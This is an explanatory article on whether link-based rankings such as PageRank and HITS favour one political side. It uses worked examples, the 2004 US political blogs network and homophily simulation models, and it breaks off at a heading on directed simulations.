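# Political Fairness of Link-Based Rankings: Whether They Amplify One Side and How to Audit Them

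## How links between sites become a ranking

A link-based ranking orders websites using the hyperlinks between them. The idea comes from citation analysis, where researchers judged scientific journals by how often other journals cited them. It became famous through Google, whose founders built their first search engine around a link-based score called PageRank. When the sites have political sides, their order has political consequences because few readers go far down a list. The main question is whether such a ranking gives one side more visibility than its share of the network. A more practical question is how an outsider could check this using the links and the ranked list, without access to the company that runs the ranking.

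### Counting incoming links

The web is a directed graph, a set of nodes (sites) connected by arrows (links). If a small blog links to a newspaper, the newspaper gains an incoming link but the blog does not. The simplest link-based ranking counts each site's incoming links and sorts the sites by that total.

Kleinberg (1999), in *Hubs, Authorities, and Communities*, explains why computer scientists wanted more than a count of incoming links. Suppose two obscure journals have the same number of citations, but many of the first journal's citations come from *Science* and *Nature*. Most people would rank the first journal higher. Similarly, a web page with very few incoming links may still be prominent if the home pages of Yahoo! and Netscape, among the best-known sites of the 1990s, link to it. But ranking sites this way is circular, because each site's importance depends on the importance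 of the sites that link to it. PageRank and HITS, the two algorithms that matter most for the political cases, handle this circularity differently.

### PageRank

Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, explained PageRank through an imaginary "random surfer". The surfer starts on a random page and keeps clicking links, never going back, but eventually gets bored and starts again on another random page. A page's PageRank is the long-run chance of finding the surfer there.

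At each step, the reader jumps with probability γ, the restart probability, to a site chosen at random, with all sites equally likely. Otherwise the reader follows one of the current site's outgoing links, also chosen with equal probability. If the site has no outgoing links, *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the reader jumps to a random site next. The usual value of γ is 0.15, which gives an average of between five and six clicks before a restart if every site has outgoing links.

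For a network of n sites, the score p(i) of site i then satisfies

p(i) = γ/n + (1 − γ) × [ Σ p(j)/out(j) + S/n ]

The sum runs over the sites j that link to i, out(j) is the number of outgoing links of j, and S is the combined score of all sites with no outgoing links. Each site divides its score equally among the sites it links to, so a link adds more to i's score when the linking site has a higher score or, at the same score, fewer outgoing links. To solve the equation, a program gives every site the score 1/n, computes the right-hand side, puts the results back in, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

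Notation differs between papers, which can mislead anyone trying to reproduce a result. Brin and Page call 1 − γ the damping factor and write it as d = 0.85. Perra and Fortunato (2008), in *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks*, use the same name for the restart probability γ, which they write as q and set to 0.15. Brin and Page also omit the division by n in the first term, so if every page has an outgoing link, their scores add up to n, not to 1 as they state. The order of the sites is unaffected.

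In a small example, sites A and B are left-leaning, and C and D are right-leaning. A links to C, B links to A and C, C links to D, and D links to none of the others. Each site starts with a score of 0.25.

In the first round, every site receives 0.15/4 = 0.0375 from restarts and 0.85 × 0.25/4 = 0.0531 from the jumps out of D, for a total of 0.0906. B gets nothing more because no site links to it. A also gets half of B's 0.2125, or 0.1063, and reaches 0.197. C gets the other half of B's and all of A's 0.2125, and reaches 0.409. D gets C's 0.2125 and reaches 0.303.

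| Site | Side | Incoming links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 1 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.172 |
| B | left | 0 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| C | right | 2 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.308 | 0.296 | 0.318 |
| D | right | 1 | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.450 | 0.395 | 0.390 |

After one round C leads, as it would in a count of links. D overtakes it in the second round and stays ahead. D has only one incoming link, but that link comes from C, which links to no other site and so passes score only to D.

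The restart probability, γ, controls how much of this happens. Perra and Fortunato show that at γ = 1 the reader only ever jumps, so every site gets a score of 1/n. Just below 1, if all sites have the same number of outgoing links, the part of a site's score above the minimum is proportional to its number of incoming links. Lower values let longer chains of links count. PageRank at γ = 0.15 therefore partly treats sites equally, partly counts their incoming links, and partly weights those links by who makes them.

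### HITS

Kleinberg started from a case that PageRank's logic handles badly. The home pages of the big search engines were all important pages on one topic, yet they did not link to each other, because they were competitors. What tied them together was a crowd of resource lists that linked to all of them at once. He therefore gave each page two scores. An authority is a prominent source on the topic, and a hub is a page that directs readers to authorities. The two update rules of HITS are:

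- the authority score of a site is the sum of the hub scores of the sites that link to it;
- the hub score of a site is the sum of the authority scores of the sites it links to.

A program applies the rules in turn and rescales the scores after each round so that they do not grow without limit. The method uses no restart. A hub also does not divide its score among its links, so a site with two hundred links passes its full hub score to each linked site.

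On the four sites, with all hub scores starting at 1, the first authority scores are the incoming link counts: 1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The hub scores then become 2, 3, 1 and 0, in the same order. The next authority scores are 3, 0, 5 and 1, followed by 8, 0, 13 and 1. D's score stays at 1 while A's and C's grow, so D's share of the total shrinks. In the limit, C has 0.618 of the total authority, A has 0.382, and D, the top site under PageRank, has zero.

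Substituting the first rule into the second shows why. As Perra and Fortunato note, a site's authority then depends on the authority of the sites that are linked from the same sites as it is. B links to both A and C, but no site links to both D and another site. HITS therefore concentrates authority in the group of sites that the same hubs link to, and in a political network that group may well belong to one side. B is the best hub, although no site links to it.

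### Network share, top-k share and PageRank share

Several different numbers can describe how a political side fares in a network like this, and they need not agree. Its **network share** is the fraction of all sites that belong to it. Its **top-k share** is the fraction of the first k places in the ranking that its sites hold. Its **PageRank share** is the sum of its sites' PageRank scores, as a fraction of the total. For the left in the four-site network:

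| Measure | Left's value |
|---|---|
| Network share | 50% |
| Share of incoming links | 25% |
| PageRank share | 29% |
| Top-2 share, ranked by PageRank | 0% |
| Top-3 share, ranked by PageRank | 33% |
| Top-2 share, ranked by HITS authority | 50% |

Top-k share is closest to what a reader sees, but it is coarse. In a top ten, replacing one side's site with the other's changes each side's share by ten percentage points. Top-k share also treats first and tenth place alike, which measures of exposure (the attention each place receives) are meant to correct. PageRank share has no cut-off, so it avoids these jumps, but it ignores order. A side with hundreds of middling sites can therefore have a large PageRank share and no sites in the top ten.

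Judging whether a side is over-represented requires a **baseline** for comparison. The **representation ratio** is the side's top-k share divided by its share on that baseline. A ratio above 1 means the side is over-represented relative to the baseline, and a ratio below 1 means it is under-represented. PageRank share can replace top-k share in the numerator, as long as one states the substitution.

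Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues computed each side's share of the nodes and of the PageRank in real political networks. In a network of 92 books on US politics, where books were linked if the same customers bought them, left-leaning books were 47% of the titles and had 46% of the PageRank. In a network of retweets, the left had 61% of the accounts and 57% of the PageRank. The gap was much larger among US political blogs from the 2004 election, where the left had 48% of the blogs but 33% of the PageRank, or 0.69 times its share of the blogs.

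Even a near-perfect match can hide large differences between readers. For the book network, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues also computed personalised PageRank, in which the reader always restarts at one chosen book. The left's share was mostly between 0.8 and 1 for readers who restarted at a left-leaning book, and mostly between 0 and 0.2 for those who restarted at a right-leaning one. Hardly any reader in the model had a balanced view, but the total came out even because the two camps were about the same size.

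### Two meanings of "amplifies"

Readers might conclude from the blog figure of 33% against 48% that PageRank amplifies the right. That claim could mean either of two things, and each requires different evidence.

The weaker claim is that one side gets more visibility than its share of sites. The blog figure supports this claim directly but doesn't explain the difference. Bloggers may have linked to right-leaning blogs more often, in which case any ranking that gives substantial weight to links would have placed those blogs higher.

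The stronger claim is that a side's share of the top results exceeds its share of incoming links. Such an excess would mean that the algorithm has added something beyond the choices of the people who made the links. In the four-site network, the left's top-3 share under PageRank is 33%. Its representation ratio is 0.67 against sites and 1.33 against links, so it is underrepresented relative to its share of sites but overrepresented relative to its share of links.

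However, a ratio above 1 on the link baseline does not prove that the algorithm is responsible. Sorting the four sites by incoming links alone gives the same top three, C, A and D, so the left still has 33%. The 1.33 comes from cutting the list at three. This can also happen on a large scale if one side's links all go to a few sites while the other side's are spread thinly over many. Those few heavily linked sites will fill the top of the list under plain link counting, even when both sides have the same total number of links. A cleaner test compares top-k share under PageRank with top-k share under link counting, and PageRank share with the share of incoming links.

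On the second of these comparisons the left does gain something in the example, 29% against 25%. Adding up the PageRank equation over all the sites of a group shows where it comes from:

PageRank share = γ × network share + (1 − γ) × Σ p(j) × f(j)

The sum runs over all sites, and f(j) is the fraction of j's outgoing links that go to the group. For a site without outgoing links, f(j) is the group's network share. Of the left's 29.2 percentage points, 7.5 come from restarts, 16.6 from the jumps out of D, and only 5.1 from links that the reader follows. The left's gain over its link share therefore comes from random jumps, which land on each side in proportion to its number of sites, and not from links by influential sites. This effect can be large in a network with many dead ends, so it is the first thing to check when PageRank seems to help a poorly linked side.

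Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau (2024), in *Fairness Rising from the Ranks*, found that PageRank mirrors the distribution of links for most positions in the ranking, whereas HITS can amplify a bias that the links already contain. Perra and Fortunato compared the order by PageRank with the order by incoming links on 794,184 pages of the .gov domain. They found a Kendall's τ of only 0.155, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 reversed ones, though pages with equal link counts may account for part of the low figure. These findings can both be true, because an algorithm can reorder thousands of individual sites and still leave each group's share of the top places about the same, if the sites that rise and the sites that fall are spread over both groups.

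Neither baseline is neutral. A count of sites gives an abandoned blog the same weight as a national newspaper. It also depends on who compiled the list. If the compiler adds two hundred blogs from one side that nobody links to, that side becomes under-represented in the ranking. A count of links avoids these problems but includes any bias in how people link. If members of the larger camp link mostly to each other, a ranking that reproduces this habit passes the test. The count also includes links made in criticism, so a blogger who links to an opponent's post to attack it still raises the opponent's score. Critics of news rankings have proposed other baselines, such as audience size or quality.

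### Search engines use more than links

Google still uses PageRank, but as one factor among many. Google's public guide to its ranking systems lists it among the core systems, with a note that the way it works has changed a lot since launch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, reports more than 100 raw signals. One of them, Navboost, measures how often users click on a given page for a given query. PageRank is one of the factors behind the separate signals for page quality.

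In a September 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia likewise treated PageRank as an input to the quality score, and it quoted an exhibit that describes PageRank as "relating to distance from a known good source". If that is accurate, the current version no longer treats all sites as equal starting points, unlike the equation above with its uniform jumps, and the choice of good sources could itself shift visibility from one side to the other. Finding or not finding a political tilt in textbook PageRank on a network of blogs is therefore weak evidence about Google's results pages.

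## The 2004 US political blogs: PageRank and HITS favour opposite sides

Researchers studying how link-based rankings treat two political sides often use a network of American blogs from around the 2004 presidential election. Adamic and Glance (2005) collected it for *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election*, which measured how much liberal and conservative bloggers linked to each other. They gave every blog a political label and released the links, so other researchers could later run PageRank and HITS on the same data and see which side ranked higher.

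### How the network was made

Adamic and Glance took their list of blogs from online directories such as eTalkingHead, BlogCatalog, CampaignLine and Blogarama, which sorted political blogs by leaning. The directories overlapped little, and some listed a single blog under conflicting categories. Adamic and Glance left out libertarian, independent and moderate blogs, which were far fewer. On February 8, 2005, three months after the election, they downloaded the front page of each blog and looked for links to other political blogs. About thirty blogs missing from the directories had seventeen or more links from blogs on the list. They added these and chose a side for each by hand, based on its posts and its blogroll (a sidebar list of links to other blogs).

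The paper counts 1,494 blogs, but the released file has 1,490, of which 758 are liberal and 732 conservative. Netzschleuder's *polblogs* (2020) lists 19,090 links in the file, 65 of them repeats, and 266 blogs with no links in either direction. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.PolBlogs*, a machine-learning library's copy, has 19,025 links, the number left after removing the repeats. All but two of the linked blogs form a connected piece of 1,222. Anyone comparing results needs to know which version a paper used, because the unlinked blogs are mostly liberal. Liberals make up 51% of the network with those blogs included and 48% without them.

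For both liberal and conservative blogs, 91% of links went to blogs on the same side. Conservative blogs linked to 15.1 others on average and liberal blogs to 13.6. Nearly all of this difference comes from blogs that linked to no others, which were 26% of the liberal blogs and 16% of the conservative ones. Among blogs with at least one outgoing link, both sides averaged about 18.

The sides differed more in where their links went. At least one incoming link reached 82% of the conservative blogs but only 67% of the liberal ones, so the liberals' links went to a smaller share of their blogs. Adamic and Glance found a similar pattern in the posts that twenty leading blogs on each side published between late August and mid-November 2004. The liberals' citations were concentrated on fewer of the twenty blogs. The conservatives also cited one another more often, 2,110 times against 1,511, although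 they wrote 16% fewer posts.

### The top tens

Perra and Fortunato ranked the 1,490 blogs by several measures and listed the top ten for each, with their political labels. The last column below is the liberals' share of the top ten divided by their 50.9% share of the network.

| Ranking | Liberal places | Conservative places | Liberals' representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming links | 4 | 6 | 0.79 |
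| PageRank | 4 | 6 | 0.79 |
| HITS authority | 9 | 1 | 1.77 |
| HITS hub score | 10 | 0 | 1.97 |

The left's lead under HITS is very large, but the right leads only slightly under PageRank, where the left's four places out of ten are one short of an even split. Ten tosses of a fair coin give four heads or fewer 38% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. Places in a ranking are not independent tosses, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

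PageRank also did not create the right's lead. Sorting by incoming links gives the same 6–4 split and changes only one name, replacing truthlaidbear.com with andrewsullivan.com, both labelled conservative. Other rankings from the time also leaned right. Adamic and Glance reproduce the top tens of three services that ranked blogs by links or citations, in which liberals held three, three and four places. Liberals held five places on a fourth list, which SiteMeter compiled from traffic. The left may therefore have done a little better with readers than with people who made links, though SiteMeter covered only the blogs that used its counter.

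Daily Kos, Eschaton, Talking Points Memo, Washington Monthly and Instapundit appear on both the PageRank and HITS lists. The other five places on PageRank's list go to the conservative sites Blogs for Bush, Michelle Malkin, the Drudge Report, Power Line and Andrew Sullivan. On the HITS list, they go to the liberal blogs TalkLeft, Juan Cole, Matthew Yglesias, Pandagon and Digby's blog. A plain count of links does not explain the difference, since 221 blogs linked to Power Line and only 118 to Digby's in Adamic and Glance's table.

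The left's lead also continues below tenth place. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2020) found in *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics* that liberals held 82% of the top 100 under HITS, and still held 77% after one blog, liberaloasis.com, was deleted.

Perra and Fortunato also compared the complete rankings and found a Kendall's τ of only 0.14 between PageRank and HITS authority. If there are no ties, this means that the two rankings agree on the order of 57% of all pairs of blogs and disagree on 43%, which is close to what two random orders would give. But τ between PageRank and incoming links was also 0.14, even though those two rankings gave each side the same number of places in the top ten, so a low τ does not by itself show a political gap. The statistic gives every pair of blogs equal weight, and most pairs consist of two blogs that hardly anyone linked to.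 Counting each side's places near the top is a better way to find out who is visible.

### A doubt about the 33% PageRank share

The top ten leaves out more than 99% of the blogs. Across all 1,222 blogs in the connected piece, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found that the left had 33% of the PageRank, which puts the right much further ahead than the top ten does. They attribute the gap to the conservatives' stronger homophily, since a side that makes more cross-links than it gets back passes score to its opponents. In their data, liberals made 28% of the cross-links expected if bloggers ignored politics, and conservatives made less than 4%.

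These ratios are hard to reconcile with Adamic and Glance's counts. Conservative blogs made roughly 10,000 links, so the ratio for conservatives implies that only about 170 went to liberal blogs. But Adamic and Glance also list how many blogs from each side linked to each of forty leading blogs, and these figures add up to 338 links from conservatives to just twenty liberal blogs and 279 from liberals to twenty conservative ones. Restricting the data to the connected piece cannot explain the mismatch, because any blog that links to Daily Kos belongs to that piece.

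The posts from the election period support the same conclusion. The leading conservative blogs cited the leading liberal ones 312 times, and the liberal blogs cited the conservative ones 247 times. *A Tale of Two Blogospheres* (2010) also lists Adamic and Glance's paper among those that found the two sides linked fairly symmetrically.

A rough calculation shows how much the liberals' PageRank share depends on how often each side links to the other. It assumes that every blog sends its side's average fraction of links to the other side, and it ignores blogs without outgoing links. With Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues' ratios, about 15% of liberal links and 1.7% of conservative links cross over, and the equation for a group's PageRank share gives liberals about 30%, close to the reported 33%. If 9% of links cross in each direction, as Adamic and Glance's overall figure suggests, the equation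 gives 49%, almost the same as the liberals' share of the blogs.

The calculation is crude, because a few heavily linked blogs hold much of the score and may link differently from the average blog. Still, the 33% seems to depend on cross-link ratios that Adamic and Glance's table contradicts. Anyone with the released file could check this by recomputing both numbers. Until then, the top ten is the safer evidence about PageRank on these blogs, and it shows only a slight lean to the right.

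### Why HITS concentrates on one side

The left's lead under HITS comes from the way HITS repeats its two update rules. Let A be a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if blog i links to blog j, and a 0 otherwise. One full round of HITS multiplies the authority scores by the matrix AᵀA, whose entry for any two blogs is the number of blogs that link to both. After many rounds, the scores settle on the principal eigenvector of AᵀA. An eigenvector is a set of scores that another round only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. The principal eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue.

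If no blog links to both sides, each side has its own largest eigenvalue, and in the long run each round multiplies that side's scores by it. After enough rounds, the side with the larger eigenvalue has practically all the authority, however small the difference between the two eigenvalues.

A side's eigenvalue depends on how much its hubs link to the same sites. If every hub links to d sites and every site has links from e hubs, the eigenvalue is d × e, regardless of the number of hubs and sites. A community of a hundred hubs and a hundred sites, where each hub links to five sites and each site has links from five hubs, has 500 links and an eigenvalue of 25. Six hubs that all link to the same six sites have only 36 links but an eigenvalue of 36, so HITS would give all the hub and authority scores to the smaller community.

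Lempel and Moran (2000), in *The stochastic approach for link-structure analysis (SALSA) and the TKC effect*, call this the tightly knit community effect. A small, densely interlinked set of sites scores high even if they are not authoritative on the topic or cover only one aspect of it. In February 1999, they collected pages for several search queries and ranked them with HITS. For "movies", the top thirty authorities were all pages of Microsoft's MSN portal. A group of city movie guides, also part of Microsoft's network, linked to almost all of these pages, and hardly any other site in the collection linked to them.

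For the query "abortion", all of the top ten authorities under HITS were sites that opposed abortion. Lempel and Moran's alternative, SALSA, gave six places to supporters of abortion rights and four to opponents. SALSA models a reader who repeatedly goes backwards along a random incoming link to a hub, then forwards along one of that hub's links. Lempel and Moran proved that in a connected network this reader visits each site in proportion to its number of incoming links. SALSA's even-handed list is therefore close to a ranking by number of incoming links. Adamic and Glance mention an earlier study that found anti-abortion sites more densely linked than abortion-rights sites, which fits the HITS result.

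HITS thus favoured a conservative cause in 1999 and liberal blogs in 2005. It has no fixed political lean, and the side it favours depends on how sites link to one another.

On both sides, blogs that linked out at all made about 18 links each, but the liberals' links went to a smaller group of sites. The eigenvalue depends on how many hubs choose the same sites, so this overlap probably gave the left the larger eigenvalue and its success with HITS, although Perra and Fortunato did not compute the two sides' eigenvalues separately. This is consistent with Adamic and Glance's description of the conservative blogs as the more densely linked community, which is based on how many blogs take part in linking and how often they cite one another.

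HITS, unlike PageRank, does not divide a hub's score among its links, so long blogrolls that name the same favourites also count heavily. Perra and Fortunato's results for another measure, α-centrality, suggest that this matters. α-centrality gives every site a small fixed score and adds a fixed fraction of the score of each site that links to it, also without dividing that score among the linking site's links. At least nine of the top ten blogs by α-centrality were liberal.

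### A worked example: 25 against 24

In a network of twenty sites, ten on each side, a small difference in link structure is enough to make PageRank and HITS favour opposite sides. Five liberal hubs each link to the same five liberal sites, and six conservative hubs each link to the same four conservative sites. There are no other links, so the liberal side has 25 of the 49 links. Each linked liberal site has five incoming links, and each linked conservative site has six.

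The eigenvalues are 5 × 5 = 25 for the left and 4 × 6 = 24 for the right. If all hub scores start at 1, the first round gives each liberal site an authority score of 5 and each conservative site 6. In every later round, the liberal scores grow by a factor of 25 and the conservative scores by 24, so each liberal site outscores each conservative site from the sixth round on. The left has 51% of all authority after one round, 69% after twenty and 98% after a hundred, approaching 100%. A program that stops after twenty rounds would report a mixed result, so an audit of HITS should state how many rounds it ran.

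PageRank treats the same network quite differently. No site links to the hubs, so each hub has only the basic score b that every site receives from random jumps. With γ = 0.15, the scores are:

- each liberal site: b + 0.85 × 5 × b/5 = 1.85b
- each conservative site: b + 0.85 × 6 × b/4 = 2.275b

The left's hubs and sites have a total PageRank of 14.25b and the right's have 15.1b, so the left's share is 48.6%. The top four sites are all conservative. A reader who sees only those four sees nothing from the left, although the left has half the sites, slightly more than half the links and nearly half the PageRank. Ranking sites by incoming links puts the same four on top, because the right's links go to four sites and the left's are spread over five.

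Adding a seventh conservative hub that links to the same four sites raises the right's eigenvalue to 4 × 7 = 28, which makes HITS switch completely to favouring the right.

| Left's value | Six conservative hubs | Seven conservative hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Network share | 50% | 47.6% |
| Share of incoming links | 51.0% | 47.2% |
| PageRank share | 48.6% | 45.7% |
| Top-4 share by PageRank | 0% | 0% |
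| Share of HITS authority | 100% | 0% |
| Top-4 share by HITS authority | 100% | 0% |

Adding one site with four links lowers the left's share of PageRank by about three percentage points and its share of HITS authority by 100 percentage points.

In real networks, links between the two sides weaken this effect. In the example with six conservative hubs, if one liberal hub also links to one conservative site, the left's share of HITS authority falls from 100% to 62%, because score can now flow between the groups. All five liberal sites still rank above all four conservative ones, so a reader who looks only at the top five would notice no change.

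The actual blogs seem to be in a similar position, with links from liberal blogs counting for more than links from conservative ones, which still count for something. Instapundit, the only conservative blog in the HITS top ten, had links from 43 liberal blogs and 234 conservative ones. If a link from a conservative blog is worth 0.4 of a link from a liberal one, the top ten of the forty leading blogs in Adamic and Glance's table are the same ten as in the HITS authority list, with Instapundit sixth in both. If links from conservative blogs were worth nothing, all ten would be liberal.

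### Checking the labels

All these counts depend on the political labels. In a preprint of their paper, Adamic and Glance allow for a dozen or so mislabelled blogs and argue that these would not affect their results much. That is reasonable for averages over more than a thousand blogs, but a single wrong label can noticeably change the balance in a top ten.

The labels that Adamic and Glance assigned by hand deserve the most attention. Netzschleuder repeats the compilers' warning that these are even more prone to error than the directory labels, and they belong to blogs with at least seventeen incoming links, which are more likely than most to rank high. Adamic and Glance also based them partly on the blogs' links. If they called a blog liberal because it linked to liberal blogs, its links will mostly stay within its side by construction, and the network will look a little more divided than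 it was.

Perra and Fortunato's lists appear to mislabel lashawnbarber.com as Democratic. Its author, La Shawn Barber, was generally known as a conservative commentator. The site appears only in their ranking by outgoing links, so correcting the label would reduce the liberals' places there from six to five and leave the top tens by incoming links, PageRank and HITS unchanged. The same ranking marks presidentboxer.blogspot.com as Republican, but the name suggests support for Barbara Boxer, then a Democratic senator from California, though it could be a joke. If both labels are wrong, correcting them would leave the liberals with six places.

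Two other sites may be labelled correctly but not belong in a ranking of political blogs. Adamic and Glance left the Drudge Report out of their own top twenty because it mainly filtered mainstream news. The Truth Laid Bear published a ranking of blogs, so bloggers had reasons to link to it unrelated to its politics. Removing both sites would leave four liberal and four conservative blogs in the top ten by incoming links, with two places to fill. The right's small lead in that list therefore depends partly on what counts as a political blog.

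Labelling each blog either liberal or conservative can also hide the fact that some blogs draw links from both sides. Andrew Sullivan's blog is labelled conservative in the file, but 59 of the 145 blogs that linked to it were liberal.

### What the age and selection of the data limit

The near-even split of 758 to 732 depends on which directories Adamic and Glance used, and these overlapped little, so it is not a census of American bloggers. One source named in the released file is called LeftyDirectory. Adamic and Glance also left out moderates and independents, so any visibility one side loses must go to the other.

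The links are also older than the crawl date suggests. Most came from blogrolls, which bloggers seldom updated. In February 2005, 39 blogs still linked to allahpundit.com, whose author had retired in December, and 23 still linked to John Kerry's campaign blog, which had posted nothing since October. A ranking based on these links partly reflects past popularity. Citations in posts are more current, but Adamic and Glance found that the top twenty blogs by citations changed from month to month.

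The network also omits news sites, which the forty leading blogs cited about 13,100 times in their posts, compared with about 4,200 citations of one another. Both sides linked to some of the same newspapers, and the New York Times had almost equal numbers of links from each. Including these papers would have given liberal and conservative hubs more targets in common, and HITS might have separated the two sides less sharply. A search engine ranks newspapers and blogs together, so its results could differ from all four top tens for this reason alone.

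The mathematics of the tightly knit community effect applies to any network, but the direction of the lean found here does not generalise. It depended on which blogs a few hundred Americans linked to in their sidebars in February 2005, and a later crawl could have ranked the other side higher.

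## Simulated networks: when link ranking shrinks or enlarges a group's share

The two sides in the 2004 blog network differed in several ways at once, so this single network cannot show which difference affected the rankings. Researchers therefore also simulate networks, where they can change one thing at a time. Most of this work studies minorities, such as women in a scientific field, so its results may not apply directly to two political sides of about equal size.

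### Growing a network

A growth model starts with a few sites and adds others one by one. Each new site belongs to one of two groups and links to a fixed number of existing sites. The researcher sets the size of the groups, the strength of homophily, and whether new sites are more likely to link to sites that already have many links. This tendency, called preferential attachment, turns small early leads in links into large ones and produces the pattern seen on the real web, where a few sites have many links and most have hardly any.

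In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) combined popularity and group preference in one rule. A newcomer links to an existing site with probability proportional to the site's number of links, multiplied by h if the two are in the same group and by 1 − h if they are not. At h = 0.5 newcomers ignore groups, and at h = 1 they link only to their own. Below 0.5 they prefer the other group (heterophily). Links have no direction, so each one counts for the sites at both ends. Karimi and colleagues simulated networks of 5,000 sites and ranked the sites by number of links, which is a fair approximation to PageRank in undirected networks.

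The rule determines how many links each group ends up with. Let r be the minority's network share and y its share of all link ends. Half of the link ends belong to the newcomers and half to the sites they choose, so in the long run

2y = r + ra + (1 − r)b

where a is the chance that a link made by a minority site stays in the minority, and b is the chance that a link made by a majority site goes to the minority. The attachment rule gives

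a = hy / [hy + (1 − h)(1 − y)] and b = (1 − h)y / [(1 − h)y + h(1 − y)]

For a minority with 20% of the sites, solving these equations gives:

| h | a | b | Minority's share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

At h = 0, every link joins a minority site to a majority site, so the minority has half of the link ends however small it is. Karimi and colleagues also found this in their simulations. Heterophily can more than double the minority's share, but homophily never reduces it by more than about a fifth.

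Moderate homophily hurts the minority because the two groups link across unequally, as the row for h = 0.8 shows. Majority sites send almost no links to minority sites, while minority sites still send more than half of their links to the majority, which has most of the well-linked sites. At h = 1 the groups no longer compete for links, and the minority recovers its full share. Preferential attachment makes the loss worse. At h = 0.8 the minority gets about 12% of newcomers' links, but it would get 15% if newcomers ignored how well linked each site already was.

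The minority's loss is larger at the top of the ranking than in the totals. Karimi and colleagues found that homophily left the minority under-represented among the best-linked nodes, especially in the first few per cent of the ranking. The minority was least likely to produce very well-linked nodes near h = 0.8. *Stronger together?* (2024) describes a related "homophily trap", in which a minority whose members link more to each other loses opportunities in the network. The trap arises when the minority makes up less than 25% of the network, however homophilous the majority is.

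Results from real networks match the model's at least in direction. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the same study, estimated h from three datasets and compared the top ranks with the simulated ones. In a strongly heterophilous network of sex workers and their clients, the clients were the minority and held more than their share of the top places. Women in a network of scientific co-authors held their share or somewhat less. In a citation network of physics papers, where two subfields mostly cited themselves, the smaller subfield held far less than its share.

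### A formula for two groups

When links have a direction, as they do on the web, a count of links is only a proxy for PageRank. The exact equation for a group's PageRank share uses the fraction of each site's links that go to the group. A simpler version replaces these fractions with two averages, a and b. Let p be the left's PageRank share and r its network share. As before, a is the chance that a link from a left site stays within the left, and b is the chance that a link from the other side goes to the left.

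The imaginary reader can arrive at a left-leaning site in three ways. A restart, with probability γ, leads to the left with probability r. Otherwise the reader follows a link. With probability p the link starts on the left and stays there with chance a, and with probability 1 − p it starts on the right and crosses with chance b. In the long run the share of arrivals equals the share of time spent:

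p = γr + (1 − γ)[pa + (1 − p)b]

Collecting the terms in p gives

p = [γr + (1 − γ)b] / [1 − (1 − γ)(a − b)]

*Effects of Community Structure on Search and Ranking in Information Network* already derives a community's average PageRank by balancing the flows of readers in and out of it. *Optimal ranking in networks with community structure* uses a version with random jumps, which it fits to groups of pages on the websites of two US universities. Both assume, as the first paper states explicitly, that the sites that link out of the group have, on average, the same score and the same number of links as the rest of the group. The formula is exact if a and b are averages weighted by each site's PageRank. With plain averages it is an approximation, and a bad one if a side's most prominent sites link differently from its minor ones.

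The table applies the formula to a network in which the left has 48% of the sites, with γ = 0.15. The links column assumes that every site makes the same number of links, so the left's share of incoming links is ra + (1 − r)b.

| Case | a | b | Left's share of links | Left's PageRank share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides send 10% of links across | 0.90 | 0.10 | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| Left sends 16% across, right 4% | 0.84 | 0.04 | 42.4% | 33.1% |
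| Both sides send 4% across | 0.96 | 0.04 | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| No homophily, right's sites more popular | 0.424 | 0.424 | 42.4% | 43.2% |

In the first case, both sides are strongly homophilous, but the left still gets almost exactly its share of the network, so homophily alone need not tilt the result. In the second, the left loses almost a third of its share because it sends many more links to the right than it gets back. At each click, a reader who never restarted would have a 16% chance of moving from left to right but only a 4% chance of moving from right to left, and so would spend 80% of the time on the right. Restarts raise the left's share from 20% to 33%.

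In the third case, bloggers on one side can raise that side's share of PageRank by linking to their opponents less often. If the left does this and changes nothing else, its share rises from 33% to 49%.

In the last case the left has the same share of links as in the second, but its PageRank share is ten points higher. The difference is homophily. Writing L for the left's share of links, the formula can be rearranged as

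p − r = M × (L − r), with M = (1 − γ) / [1 − (1 − γ)(a − b)]

Without homophily, M is 0.85, so PageRank slightly reduces any advantage or disadvantage in the links. At a − b = 0.8, as in the first two cases, M is 2.7. M reaches 1 at a − b = γ/(1 − γ), or about 0.18. Above that point, PageRank moves a group further from its network share than the links alone would, which is amplification in the stronger of the two senses introduced earlier. Homophily does not itself favor either group here, because it only multiplies an imbalance that has another source.

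The imbalance is zero when r(1 − a) = (1 − r)b, which means that equal numbers of links cross in each direction. If the groups differ in size, there is an imbalance even when both send the same percentage of their links across. For example, if each side sends a tenth of its links to the other, a side with only 20% of the sites gets 36% of the PageRank, because it receives many more links from the larger side than it sends back.

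With the cross-link ratios that Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues reported for the real blogs, the formula puts the left's share of PageRank at 30%, while they measured 33%. Blogs without outgoing links can account for most of this gap. The reader jumps from such a blog to a random site, which is on the left 48% of the time regardless of the blog's side. If 5% of the reader's visits on each side are to such blogs, the effective values become a = 0.83 and b = 0.04, close to the second case, and the estimate rises to 32%. The reported PageRank share is therefore consistent with the reported cross-link ratios, but Adamic and Glance's counts still contradict those ratios.

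### Directed simulations: PageRank and HITS

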